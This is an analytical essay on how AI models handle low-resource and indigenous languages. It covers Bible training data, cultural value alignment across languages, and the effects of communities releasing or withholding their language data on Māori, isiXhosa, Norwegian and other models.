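A related experiment by the same group produced a worse failure. Cavalin, Domingues and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Rogue Memorization in Many-to-One Multilingual Translators of Extremely-Low-Resource Languages*, trained translators on the New Testament in up to 39 indigenous languages of Brazil. Each English verse appeared in the training data once for each language, and the translators began to memorise verses instead of translating. When given a Wapixána verse in which Jesus asks whose image is on a coin, one translator produced a verse from Revelation about stars falling like figs.

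Someone who didn't read Wapixána could not notice the mistake, and average scores didn't reveal it either. One model's BLEU score rose from 9.5 to 12.3 when it was trained on ten related languages together, partly because memorised verses scored very high when they happened to be the right ones. The problem almost disappeared when the researchers varied the English wording by using ten versions of the Bible.

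Training on Bible text doesn't always improve a translation model. *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested two models fine-tuned to translate Yucatec Maya, an indigenous language of Mexico, into Spanish. The training data ranged from no Bible text to only Bible text. Translation generally got worse as the share of Bible text rose, and adding more data that was mostly Bible text didn't help. The output showed almost no drift towards biblical Spanish, except in one model trained only on Bible text.

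The two results can be reconciled because the IBM team kept all its everyday sentences and added the Bible, while the thesis varied the mixture of the two. In Guarani Mbya, too, Bible data alone was worse than everyday data alone. Together, the results suggest that scripture can supplement a small set of everyday sentences but is a poor replacement for them.

The thesis also includes a survey of 84 Yucatec Maya speakers. They broadly supported machine translation but worried about colonial training data, data sovereignty and outsiders extracting their knowledge.

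Hutchinson argues that researchers who use sacred texts should ask how the translation was made, whether the right people took part, and whether the community accepts this use, as well as whether it makes a better tool. Few researchers do. He searched thousands of papers on language technology and found that they usually described the Bible as large, convenient and multilingual, and seldom mentioned that it is a religious text. Of the 88 papers he examined closely, 48% dealt with indigenous languages.

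He also describes how a religious organisation based in the United States could withhold text in African languages because it owned the copyright. Masakhane, the African research network, had trained machine translation models on the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines, which exist in some 300 languages. After receiving legal advice in 2023 that this infringed copyright, Masakhane asked for permission, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused.

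But Hutchinson notes that some indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and that the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted Christianity in their own way. The Hula project began with a discussion about speeding up Bible translation. A developer can't assume that a text is offensive or harmless without asking the people who speak the language.

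These experiments measure biblical words, which are limited evidence of a model's values. A translation model that writes "Jesus" for "tapirs" misrepresents the speaker, but it doesn't give moral advice. A chatbot that learned a language mainly from scripture could plausibly give more religious advice in that language, but neither the IBM studies nor the thesis tested this.

### What comes over from English

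A model that relies on transfer from English may also pick up English-speaking assumptions about what is normal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Translated text can carry the same assumptions. For example, the translated Māori sentences in FLoRes hardly mention Māori people.

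Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling ran the broadest test of models' assumptions about everyday life in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They asked four leading models to predict each society's average ratings in a survey of more than 25,000 people across 90 societies. Respondents had rated how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations.

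The models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They also predicted poorly which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation with the survey that ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about norms they consider a matter of decency.

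When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. The ratings were less close to Americans' actual survey answers. Depending on the model, the answers from between 3 and 23 other societies were closer.

Prompting in the local language helped only a little, raising the average correlation across 16 societies by 0.04 to 0.12. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and their answers differed. None of the four models reproduced that difference, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic, even when it named the country.

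Liu and colleagues got a somewhat more encouraging result with the World Values Survey. They asked eight models for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, then scored the match with a country's real answers:

A = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

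Asking in Chinese instead of English raised the average score for China from 0.812 to 0.837, and asking in German raised the score for Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. On a question with four possible answers, the improvement for China is equivalent to reducing the average error from 0.56 steps to 0.49. Across ten countries and several ways of prompting, using the survey's language helped in over 82% of 240 cases.

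The effect is real but small, and telling the models in English to answer as a person from China helped almost as much (0.836). Most of the benefit of a local language may therefore come from indicating the user's country. That would be little use to speakers of a minority language, because most people in their country belong to other groups.

Differences between languages are larger for moral dilemmas. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models dilemmas in six widely spoken languages and compared the models' verdicts with those of people who judged the same dilemmas in the same language. Agreement, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

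Farid and colleagues also analysed how their best model justified its verdicts. In every language except Hindi, it mostly weighed good and bad consequences. In Hindi, it appealed more to duty, which they consider broadly consistent with earlier research on South Asia. Yet agreement with speakers was lowest in Hindi, so reasoning that resembles local moral thinking doesn't guarantee a verdict local people would share. Some of the disagreement may come from models understanding Hindi poorly.

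The values a model expresses may depend on the language it reasons in as well as the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varies the two separately and gives an example where the verdict followed the reasoning language. If this is common, a model that is asked a question in Māori but reasons in English could reach the verdict it would give in English and then translate it.

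Differences between languages are not always evidence of different values. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete their English and Swahili sentences, more than 55% of the paired completions differed in meaning. For example, Gemini wrote in English that people would think a successful woman "was bossy or difficult", but in Swahili that perhaps she had been lucky or had help.

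But a sentence like "A doctor is known for..." has many reasonable endings. The study doesn't measure how often two English versions of the same sentence would get different completions, so we can't attribute all of the 55% to Swahili. The overall share of stereotyped completions was almost the same in both languages, at 43.4% and 44.8% for GPT-5.2. For race and ethnicity, however, it rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili, which is better evidence that the language matters. GPT-5.2 also refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones.

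A model that is more fluent in a language doesn't necessarily have values closer to its speakers'. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found no consistent relationship between fluency and shared values across model families. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested six models built for Indian languages and found that they matched Indian values and practices no better than global models did, and sometimes worse.

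### The speakers' answers, English answers, or neither?

In the low-resource languages researchers have tested, models' answers usually don't consistently match either the speakers' views or the views expressed in English. When asked directly who does which job, models gave answers close to national surveys in Kenya and Nigeria. In stories, the same models departed from the surveys more in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. In the studies of norms and opinions, using the local language usually brought models' answers slightly closer to those of people in the country, but most of the gap remained.

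A model's poor answers can also be mistaken for different values. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) found that models gave lower-quality answers to open-ended questions in low-resource languages, and that the language changed the cultural context the models used. Generic advice in Yoruba may reflect English assumptions, or the model may be too weak in Yoruba to produce anything more specific.

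Models may not always do worse in small languages. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models in 107 languages whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. For most models, the distance between their answers and people's was not significantly related to how many speakers a language had. For the model closest to people overall, the distance was 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in both Icelandic and English, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.45 (the worst possible).

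However, the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a language has. The human answers were also grouped by country, so they couldn't show whether a minority within a country would have answered differently. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

None of these studies compares a model's answers in a minority language with a survey of that language's own speakers. Kazemi and colleagues come closest. Their respondents could answer in Yoruba or Hausa, but they compare the model's answers with those of Nigeria as a whole. Any claim about whose values a chatbot expresses in Māori, Sámi or Guarani Mbya is inferred from larger languages.

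A community could find out whose values a model expresses in its language with fairly modest effort. It could write 50 questions about matters its members care about, put them to a few hundred speakers, and ask the model the same questions in the community's language and in English. It should also ask the model for stories and advice, since the model's direct answers might seem closer to the speakers' views than its other writing does.

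### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company wants Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions, religions and worldviews could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also wants Claude to respect basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture. It does not give Claude different values for different languages.

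OpenAI is more specific about language in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the February 2025 version, it asked for equally accurate and detailed answers in every language and the same standard of objectivity across cultures. It accepted that local laws and culture affect which views count as mainstream. It mentioned indigenous rights as a regional topic on which models should acknowledge the significant viewpoints, and told models not to present matters of clear moral consensus as open to debate.

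Both companies therefore aim for one set of principles, applied with an understanding of the local context. The research above suggests that understanding the context is harder. A model can't fairly describe how Sámi reindeer herders see a dispute over grazing land if its training data includes little that they wrote. Neither document gives a language's speakers authority over how the model should answer in their language, so that decision stays with the company.

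### Plural values, and values that should stay the same

Matching the speakers' values is not a clear goal when the speakers disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that preferences varied within every country. If 60% of a language's speakers think adult children should live with their parents, a model that always recommends this matches the majority's view but gives the other 40% advice they would reject.

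A model can also match the views of some community members better than those of others. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) reviews an experiment based on surveys in Egypt and the United States, in which models' answers were closer to those of people with more education and higher social status. A council that approved a model because its answers matched those of the council's own members could easily miss this disparity.

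Speakers may also want to change some of the values they hold. A model that follows the survey by Kazemi and colleagues would keep writing women into the jobs that people already associate with women. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to include a balanced range of genders, the correlation between its stories and the survey results fell from 0.45 to −0.22, because it wrote about too many women. They conclude that deployers, policymakers and the affected communities have to choose the target, since neither matching the survey nor balancing genders is neutral.

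The case for giving the same answer in every language is stronger for some questions. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They gave these to 11 models in eight languages and scored the answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

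GPT-3.5 scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The higher Hindi score is hard to defend as respect for Hindi speakers' culture, because nobody had asked them whether they wanted their rights restricted. In Zulu, scores ranged from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5, so the choice of model could matter even more than the choice of language. The Zulu figures are somewhat uncertain because Google Translate produced the scenarios, and the researchers translated the answers back into English before scoring them.

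A model could give the same answer in every language by applying English-speaking assumptions everywhere, so consistency doesn't show that the answer is right. The choice of rights also matters, because the Universal Declaration mostly protects individuals rather than indigenous peoples' collective right to control their heritage. A model could reject every restriction in the test by Samway and colleagues and still tell a user that one elder's consent is enough to publish a story that belongs to the whole community.

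## What changes in a model when a community supplies or withholds its data?

A community that dislikes how a model uses its language can offer the developer better data or refuse to supply any. Either choice changes the model only if it changes the data the developer trains on. Two copies of a model trained on the same recordings, one under CC0 and the other under the Kaitiakitanga licence, would be equally good at Māori. A licence matters because it affects who trains on the data and what else they have to do, such as letting speakers test the result.

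### Four cases

HiTZ's Basque text is an open release, so anyone may train on it. The Dholuo recordings are released on terms that users have to accept. When a community refuses to release its data, the effect depends on what else developers can find in the language. If they can find hardly anything, withholding the data keeps the model from learning the language, as it might for Makah, which had only 16 speakers. If they can use a New Testament, a Wikipedia edition or old web pages, as they can for Māori, the model will learn the language anyway.

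The table gives the likely effects, which are mostly inferred from the results in earlier sections because no experiment seems to have compared all four cases.

| | Errors | Safety | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Fall in any model whose developer uses the data | Could get better or worse | More of the speakers' own words, if the developer gives them enough weight |
| Release on terms | Fall in fewer models, because some developers decline | Could improve if the terms require safety examples or tests | As for open release, perhaps with a say over testing |
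| Withholding that works | Stay high | Many useless answers, but surveillance and voice cloning are harder too | Mostly come from other languages |
| Withholding while other data stays available | Rise, perhaps only slightly | Changes little | Come from whoever wrote the remaining text |

The effect of an open data release on safety is the hardest to predict. A community's stories, news and interviews make a model more fluent in the language but contain few examples of someone refusing a harmful request, so the model may give harmful answers where it used to produce nonsense. It also may not express the speakers' values, since the developer may still teach it how to behave almost entirely in English.

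### An invented corpus

Suppose a developer has a million words of text in a small language. The community wrote 40% of them, 30% come from the Bible, and 30% are machine translation. If the community withdraws its text and nothing replaces it, 600,000 words remain, and the Bible's share rises from 30% to 50%.

| | Before | Community text withdrawn | Withdrawn and replaced with machine translation |
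|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total words | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Community text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Bible | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Machine translation | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The amount of Bible text is the same in all three columns. The model may still write grammatical sentences after the withdrawal, but it learns the language from a narrower source.

Withdrawing the community's text would do the most harm to the model's use of everyday words. Suppose the word for "clinic" never appears in the Bible, but appears 80 times in the community's text, always correctly, and 40 times in the machine translation, where half the uses are wrong. The withdrawal would raise the share of wrong examples from 17% (20 of 120) to 50% (20 of 40). A test that used mostly biblical sentences would not detect this.

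The developer might also repeat the remaining text to keep the training run the same length. The model would then train on each verse about 1.7 times as often, which makes memorisation more likely, as in the Brazilian translation models that produced the wrong Bible verse.

The withdrawal affects only later models, and only if the developer deletes its copy of the text.

### Te Hiku Media's Whisper experiment

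Te Hiku Media tested what its own recordings could add to Whisper, a model trained on scraped data, by fine-tuning it for Māori and New Zealand English on data it manages under its Kaitiakitanga licence. The word error rate improved significantly, according to *openais whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Best of AI's summary of the Papa Reo post about Whisper. The tuned model also added punctuation and followed the speakers' exact words more closely.

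Best of AI gives no error rates from before or after the fine-tuning, so the size of the gain is unclear. The result does suggest that a community's recordings could still improve Whisper a good deal, even after its training on scraped audio. It doesn't show that Te Hiku Media's governance of the recordings caused the gain. Recordings collected by a company might have helped just as much if they were as clear and as carefully transcribed.

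The station said it would not use such a model in production, citing ethical objections and the potential harm to indigenous languages. It gave up a measured improvement as a result, but having its own models made this choice easier than it would be for a community with none.

### isiXhosa speech, before and after

Published error rates exist for isiXhosa. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lelapa AI and its partners made ViXSD, the dataset under the Esethu licence. Eight speakers, paid at a market rate, recorded about ten hours of speech by reading articles from a government magazine aloud, mostly on their own laptops.

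The researchers fine-tuned MMS, Meta's speech model, on 7 hours and 47 minutes of speech from four of the speakers. They trained only an adapter, not the whole model, and tested the fine-tuned model on 40 minutes of speech from two other speakers.

| | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMS before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 6.6% |
| After 5 passes through the data | 33.5% | 5.8% |
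| After 10 passes | 31.0% | 5.2% |
| After 15 passes | 32.1% | 5.2% |

The best version made about 13% fewer word errors than the original. It wrote fewer wrong words and added fewer extra ones, but the number of words it left out did not change significantly.

The gain is modest and may not hold for other isiXhosa speech. The test has only about 2,600 words, read by two people, so the improvement amounts to roughly 120 fewer errors. Neither person appeared in the training data, but both read from the same magazine under the same recording instructions as the people who did. Fine-tuning may partly have taught MMS the magazine's vocabulary and this project's way of writing numbers. A test on a phone call or a radio interview would give a better idea of how useful the data is.

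The experiment also adds governed data to a model, MMS, that already had some ability in isiXhosa, perhaps from training on New Testament recordings. The improvement therefore reflects what a few hours of new recordings added to that ability. Nobody fine-tuned MMS on a similar amount of ungoverned isiXhosa speech for comparison.

The Esethu licence lets anyone use the data for research free of charge, and it counts a company as African if its headquarters or majority ownership is in Africa. Lelapa also made the fine-tuned models public, so a foreign company that wants only the better recogniser may have little reason to buy the data, depending on the terms for those models.

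Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand a dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, which seems far too optimistic. They assume monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the cost of making the dataset and grows by 20% a quarter. Over twelve months, that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough to pay for less than two more hours at the original price. Releasing data under such terms could still improve models over time, but probably much more slowly than they suggest.

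### Google Maps and Māori place names

A large company may work with a language organisation when it needs speakers' help, as Google did on Māori place names. RNZ's *Maori Pronounciations* (2017) describes Say It Tika, a project by Google, Vodafone and Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, to correct the pronunciation in Google Maps after years of complaints. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media was still complaining about Google's pronunciation.

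By then Google was working on a new voice. It started the project in 2022 and signed an agreement with the commission a year later, according to 1News' *Google Maps learns to pronounce Māori place names* (2026). Developers spent about six months training the voice on recordings of an actor with a New Zealand English accent and excellent Māori pronunciation. Google released it in July 2026.

The data behind the voice includes a Māori lexicon, or word list. The commission is its guardian until a group of Māori specialists in technology and the language can take over, but that group does not exist yet. Google licenses the data for its speech model. Caroline Rainsford adds in *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* that the group should make sure Māori academics, researchers and communities can use the data and benefit from it. Rainsford runs Google in New Zealand, so this is the company's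 account of its own plans.

The head of the commission, Ngahiwi Apanui-Barr, remembers the old voice pronouncing the place name Ngaio as "N-gayo". The new voice reportedly gets such names right, but neither Google nor 1News gives an accuracy figure. The commission could produce one by having both voices read 200 place names in random order and asking fluent speakers to mark each pronunciation without knowing which voice it was.

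Even a large improvement would be hard to credit to the commission alone, since Google changed the actor and the technology as well. The task is also narrow, because the voice speaks English and has to pronounce a list of names that a few experts can check. A similar agreement might help a chatbot much less, because a chatbot has to handle sentences that nobody has checked.

The agreement doesn't show that withholding data works, either. Google also used public place-name data from the New Zealand Geographic Board. The commission mainly contributed people who could judge pronunciation, a skill a company can't scrape from the web.

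### Removing books and newspapers from a Norwegian model

Researchers can measure the effect of withholding data by training one model with a source and another without it. The most useful example is Norwegian, which is a state language with far more text than most minority languages. In 2023, rights-holders asked the Norwegian government for compensation if developers trained models on their work. The government asked the National Library to find out how much that work contributed to a model's performance.

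de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe the experiment. With the rights-holders' consent, they built one dataset of 40 billion words without the publishers' books and newspapers and another of 82 billion words with them. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each, for the same number of steps, and tested both on 28 Norwegian tasks. The model with the publishers' text scored 6.73% higher on average.

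That figure doesn't isolate the publishers' text. The researchers also added more foreign text to the larger dataset to keep the balance between languages, and the books and newspapers account for only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words.

When the smaller-dataset model was trained further on separate parts of the collection, newspapers raised its average score by 6.37% and non-fiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Some of the gain from newspapers may come from the extra training itself, but the fiction model also had extra training and scored lower, so the kind of text evidently matters. Fiction made the model's writing more varied, which few of the tests rewarded. A developer who looks only at the average could therefore undervalue the contribution of a community whose archive is mostly stories.

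The publishers' text made very little difference, however, when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more brought little benefit, or that its undisclosed training data already contained similar material. In either case, a publisher that withheld its work from a developer building on Mistral would have had little effect.

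This is also the only one of these studies that touches on values, and its evidence is weak. It ranks the models on a combined measure of social bias and truthfulness. Among the models trained from scratch, the one trained with the publishers' text ranked higher. Among those that started from Mistral, the one trained with the publishers' text is ahead in the written analysis but behind in the published ranking.

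Some rights-holders had allowed their newspapers to be used for language technology, but after seeing the results, they objected to the public release of models trained on them. The researchers removed the newspapers, about a billion words or 2.5% of the smaller dataset, and trained new models for release. These performed about as well as the old ones.

### What happens when websites opt out

The effects were even smaller in a study of English text. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed every website that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which eliminated 8% of the text. They then removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4%. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, using 100 billion tokens.

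On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the average score was 42.5 with all the text, 42.8 without the sites that had opted out, and 42.6 without those sites or the news publishers. Removing the news did not make the model worse at answering questions about recent facts and political claims.

One reason is that other websites republish the same material. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with *The New York Times*. After the removal, 0.267% still did, so the newspaper's opt-out removed only about a quarter of the overlap.

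The model trained without the opted-out sites was weaker in some specialised areas. It was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims that someone had altered to mislead it. In a separate experiment, adding medical sites back late in training noticeably improved medical knowledge. Withholding data had the most effect where a few sites held much of the good material.

A small language may be more like medicine than news, because a single broadcaster or school might hold most of the well-written text. Fan and colleagues also had plenty of other English to fill the 100 billion tokens. A developer who lost 40% of the Inuktitut text would have nothing comparable to replace it with, so the English result probably understates the effect of withholding data in a small language.

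Neither study removed a whole language. Retraining Whisper without Māori, as mmitchell proposed, would have shown what the recordings labelled as Māori contributed.

### Data strikes

Researchers call it a data strike when many people withhold or delete their data to pressure a company. *Data Leverage* (2020) suggests that strikers could target one part of a system, such as film recommendations in a single genre, and recruit the users whose data matters most. It recommends using learning curves, which show how performance changes with the amount of data, to estimate what a strike might achieve.

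Whisper's halving of errors with every sixteenfold increase in data gives a rough learning curve for speech. If it held within one language, withholding a share q of the hours would change the error rate like this:

E = E₀ × (1 − q)^(−1/4)

If the error rate with all the data, E₀, is 20%, withholding a tenth of the hours would raise it to only 20.5%, withholding half to 23.8%, and withholding nine-tenths to 35.6%. A data strike therefore has little effect on the error rate until almost everyone joins.

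Free-riding is a serious problem for a data strike, since anyone who keeps supplying data weakens the strike but still benefits if it succeeds. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes that research on collective action has long described this problem and that studies of strikes against algorithms find it too. A strike may be easier to organise for a small language. A broadcaster, a school board and a university archive may hold most of the good recordings, and persuading those three to refuse together is much easier than organising a million users of a website.

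The formula is based on the number of hours recorded, not on who is speaking. If an archive withheld only its interviews with elders, the model could become much worse at understanding elders while its average performance might barely change. Such a strike would be well targeted, but it would hurt the elders most.

Researchers also study groups that coordinate the data they supply to steer a model towards a shared goal. A community that publishes thousands of carefully written sentences does something similar, even if its members never think of it as a campaign.

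### Getting text out of existing models

A developer who can't get text from a community can use another company's model to generate some. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, tried this with Hausa, which has about 80 million speakers, and Fongbe, which has about 2 million, mostly in Benin. They wanted to help the communities, which now have to pay to use commercial models trained on their language data.

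GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received 150 English prompts for each language, asking for things like folktales, recipes and conversations at a clinic. An answer counted as usable if it had at least 20 tokens and a program identified it as the right language.

| Usable words per request | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o Mini | 154.6 | 57.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o Mini produced 23,192 usable words of Hausa and 8,574 of Fongbe for under ten cents in total. At that price, a million words would cost about $3.

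No native speaker checked the text, so its quality is unclear. The program identified all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa answers as Hausa, but only 53% of its Fongbe answers as Fongbe. Depending on the task, between a quarter and two-thirds of the sentences in the Fongbe answers seemed to be in another language, often French or English. Fongbe also uses accents to mark tone, so "kó" means harvest and "kò" means build. Adjovi and colleagues counted the accents but did not check whether they were correct.

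The models were also tested for signs of repeating their training data. Their Hausa answers had little in common with one well-known Hausa dataset, so wholesale copying from it is unlikely. But the test compared short strings of letters and could easily have missed a few copied sentences.

Withholding data protects Hausa less than Fongbe, because a developer can cheaply generate a lot of plausible Hausa with models that can already write the language. The developer would get much less plausible Fongbe and would need a speaker to sort it. In both languages, the generated text can contain only what the model has learned or can infer, so a model can't supply an elder's account of a flood if it never trained on that account.

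### Does governance itself make a difference?

None of these studies compares governed with ungoverned data of equal quantity and quality, and there may be no published study that does. The two speech experiments compare a model before and after it trained on extra recordings, so any good recordings might have produced the same gain. In Norway, the publishers' text differed from the rest in amount, subject and editing. The rights holders there are also companies and authors protecting their copyright, not a language community deciding together.

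Te Hiku Media's own models can't settle the question either, because they improved on one test while getting worse on another.

A controlled comparison for isiXhosa would take fairly few resources. Rajab and colleagues estimate that about 61 hours of isiXhosa speech are publicly available. Researchers could take 7 hours and 47 minutes of it from four speakers, with recordings and transcripts as good as ViXSD's, and fine-tune MMS on it in the same way as on ViXSD. They should then test both versions on recordings that neither project made.

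If data quality were held equal, models trained with and without community permission would probably differ little, because training doesn't depend on who gave permission. But communities may get better data because speakers trust them and experts check the transcripts, and such a test would leave out this benefit of governance. It would be more informative to give a community organisation and an outside contractor the same budget, let each collect recordings in its own way, and compare the resulting models. Speakers should also check both models' refusals and advice, since neither speech experiment measured safety or values.

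### What withholding costs and what it protects

When a community withholds its language data, speakers go without tools or use worse ones. The harder it is for a developer to find other data, the more speakers lose, but the more reason the developer has to negotiate with the community.

Jones told RNZ that half-right pronunciation is unacceptable in Māori and that "purposefully doing harm to a language" can be worse than doing nothing. His argument is plausible for a voice that learners imitate every day, but less convincing for a tool that helps someone follow a conversation with a doctor, where a rough transcript could be much better than none.

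Bargaining also works only if a company wants data in the language. Jones told Context that Te Hiku Media has turned down offers from several companies to commercialise its data, so there is demand for Māori. In the same article, Michael Running Wolf says there is a huge commercial incentive to collect indigenous language data and that many communities refuse to work with certain large corporations. That incentive may exist for languages with many speakers or official status, but it seems doubtful for a language with 16 speakers. If such a community refused, the company might leave the language out.

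Even large publishers may have little power if companies can do without licences, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026). Better ways of measuring what each source contributes would help publishers set a price but would not give them as much power as the companies. Companies can also rewrite their terms of service so that anyone who keeps using a product agrees to have their data used for training.

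Running Wolf suggests an indigenous data cooperative, which could pay communities for their data and speed up research. A company that can do without data from one small language might not want to lose data from thirty. But the communities would have to agree on terms, and a community that urgently needed a tool might leave and make its own deal.

Preventing misuse is a stronger reason to withhold some recordings than getting a better price. The synthetic Waikato voice needed less than eight hours of one woman's speech, so even a small archive could let somebody imitate a person convincingly. Keeping those recordings private prevents this, unless other recordings of the same person are available. Withholding is less effective against surveillance, because a police force could train a speech recogniser on recordings of anyone who speaks the language.

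A community can release part of its archive and withhold the rest. In the invented corpus, releasing 100,000 of its 400,000 words would lower the Bible's share from 50% to 43%. If the community picked sentences at random, about 20 of the 80 correct uses of "clinic" would return, and a third of all the examples would still be wrong. If it picked sentences for their everyday vocabulary, it could restore all 80 and still withhold the stories it doesn't want a model to reproduce.
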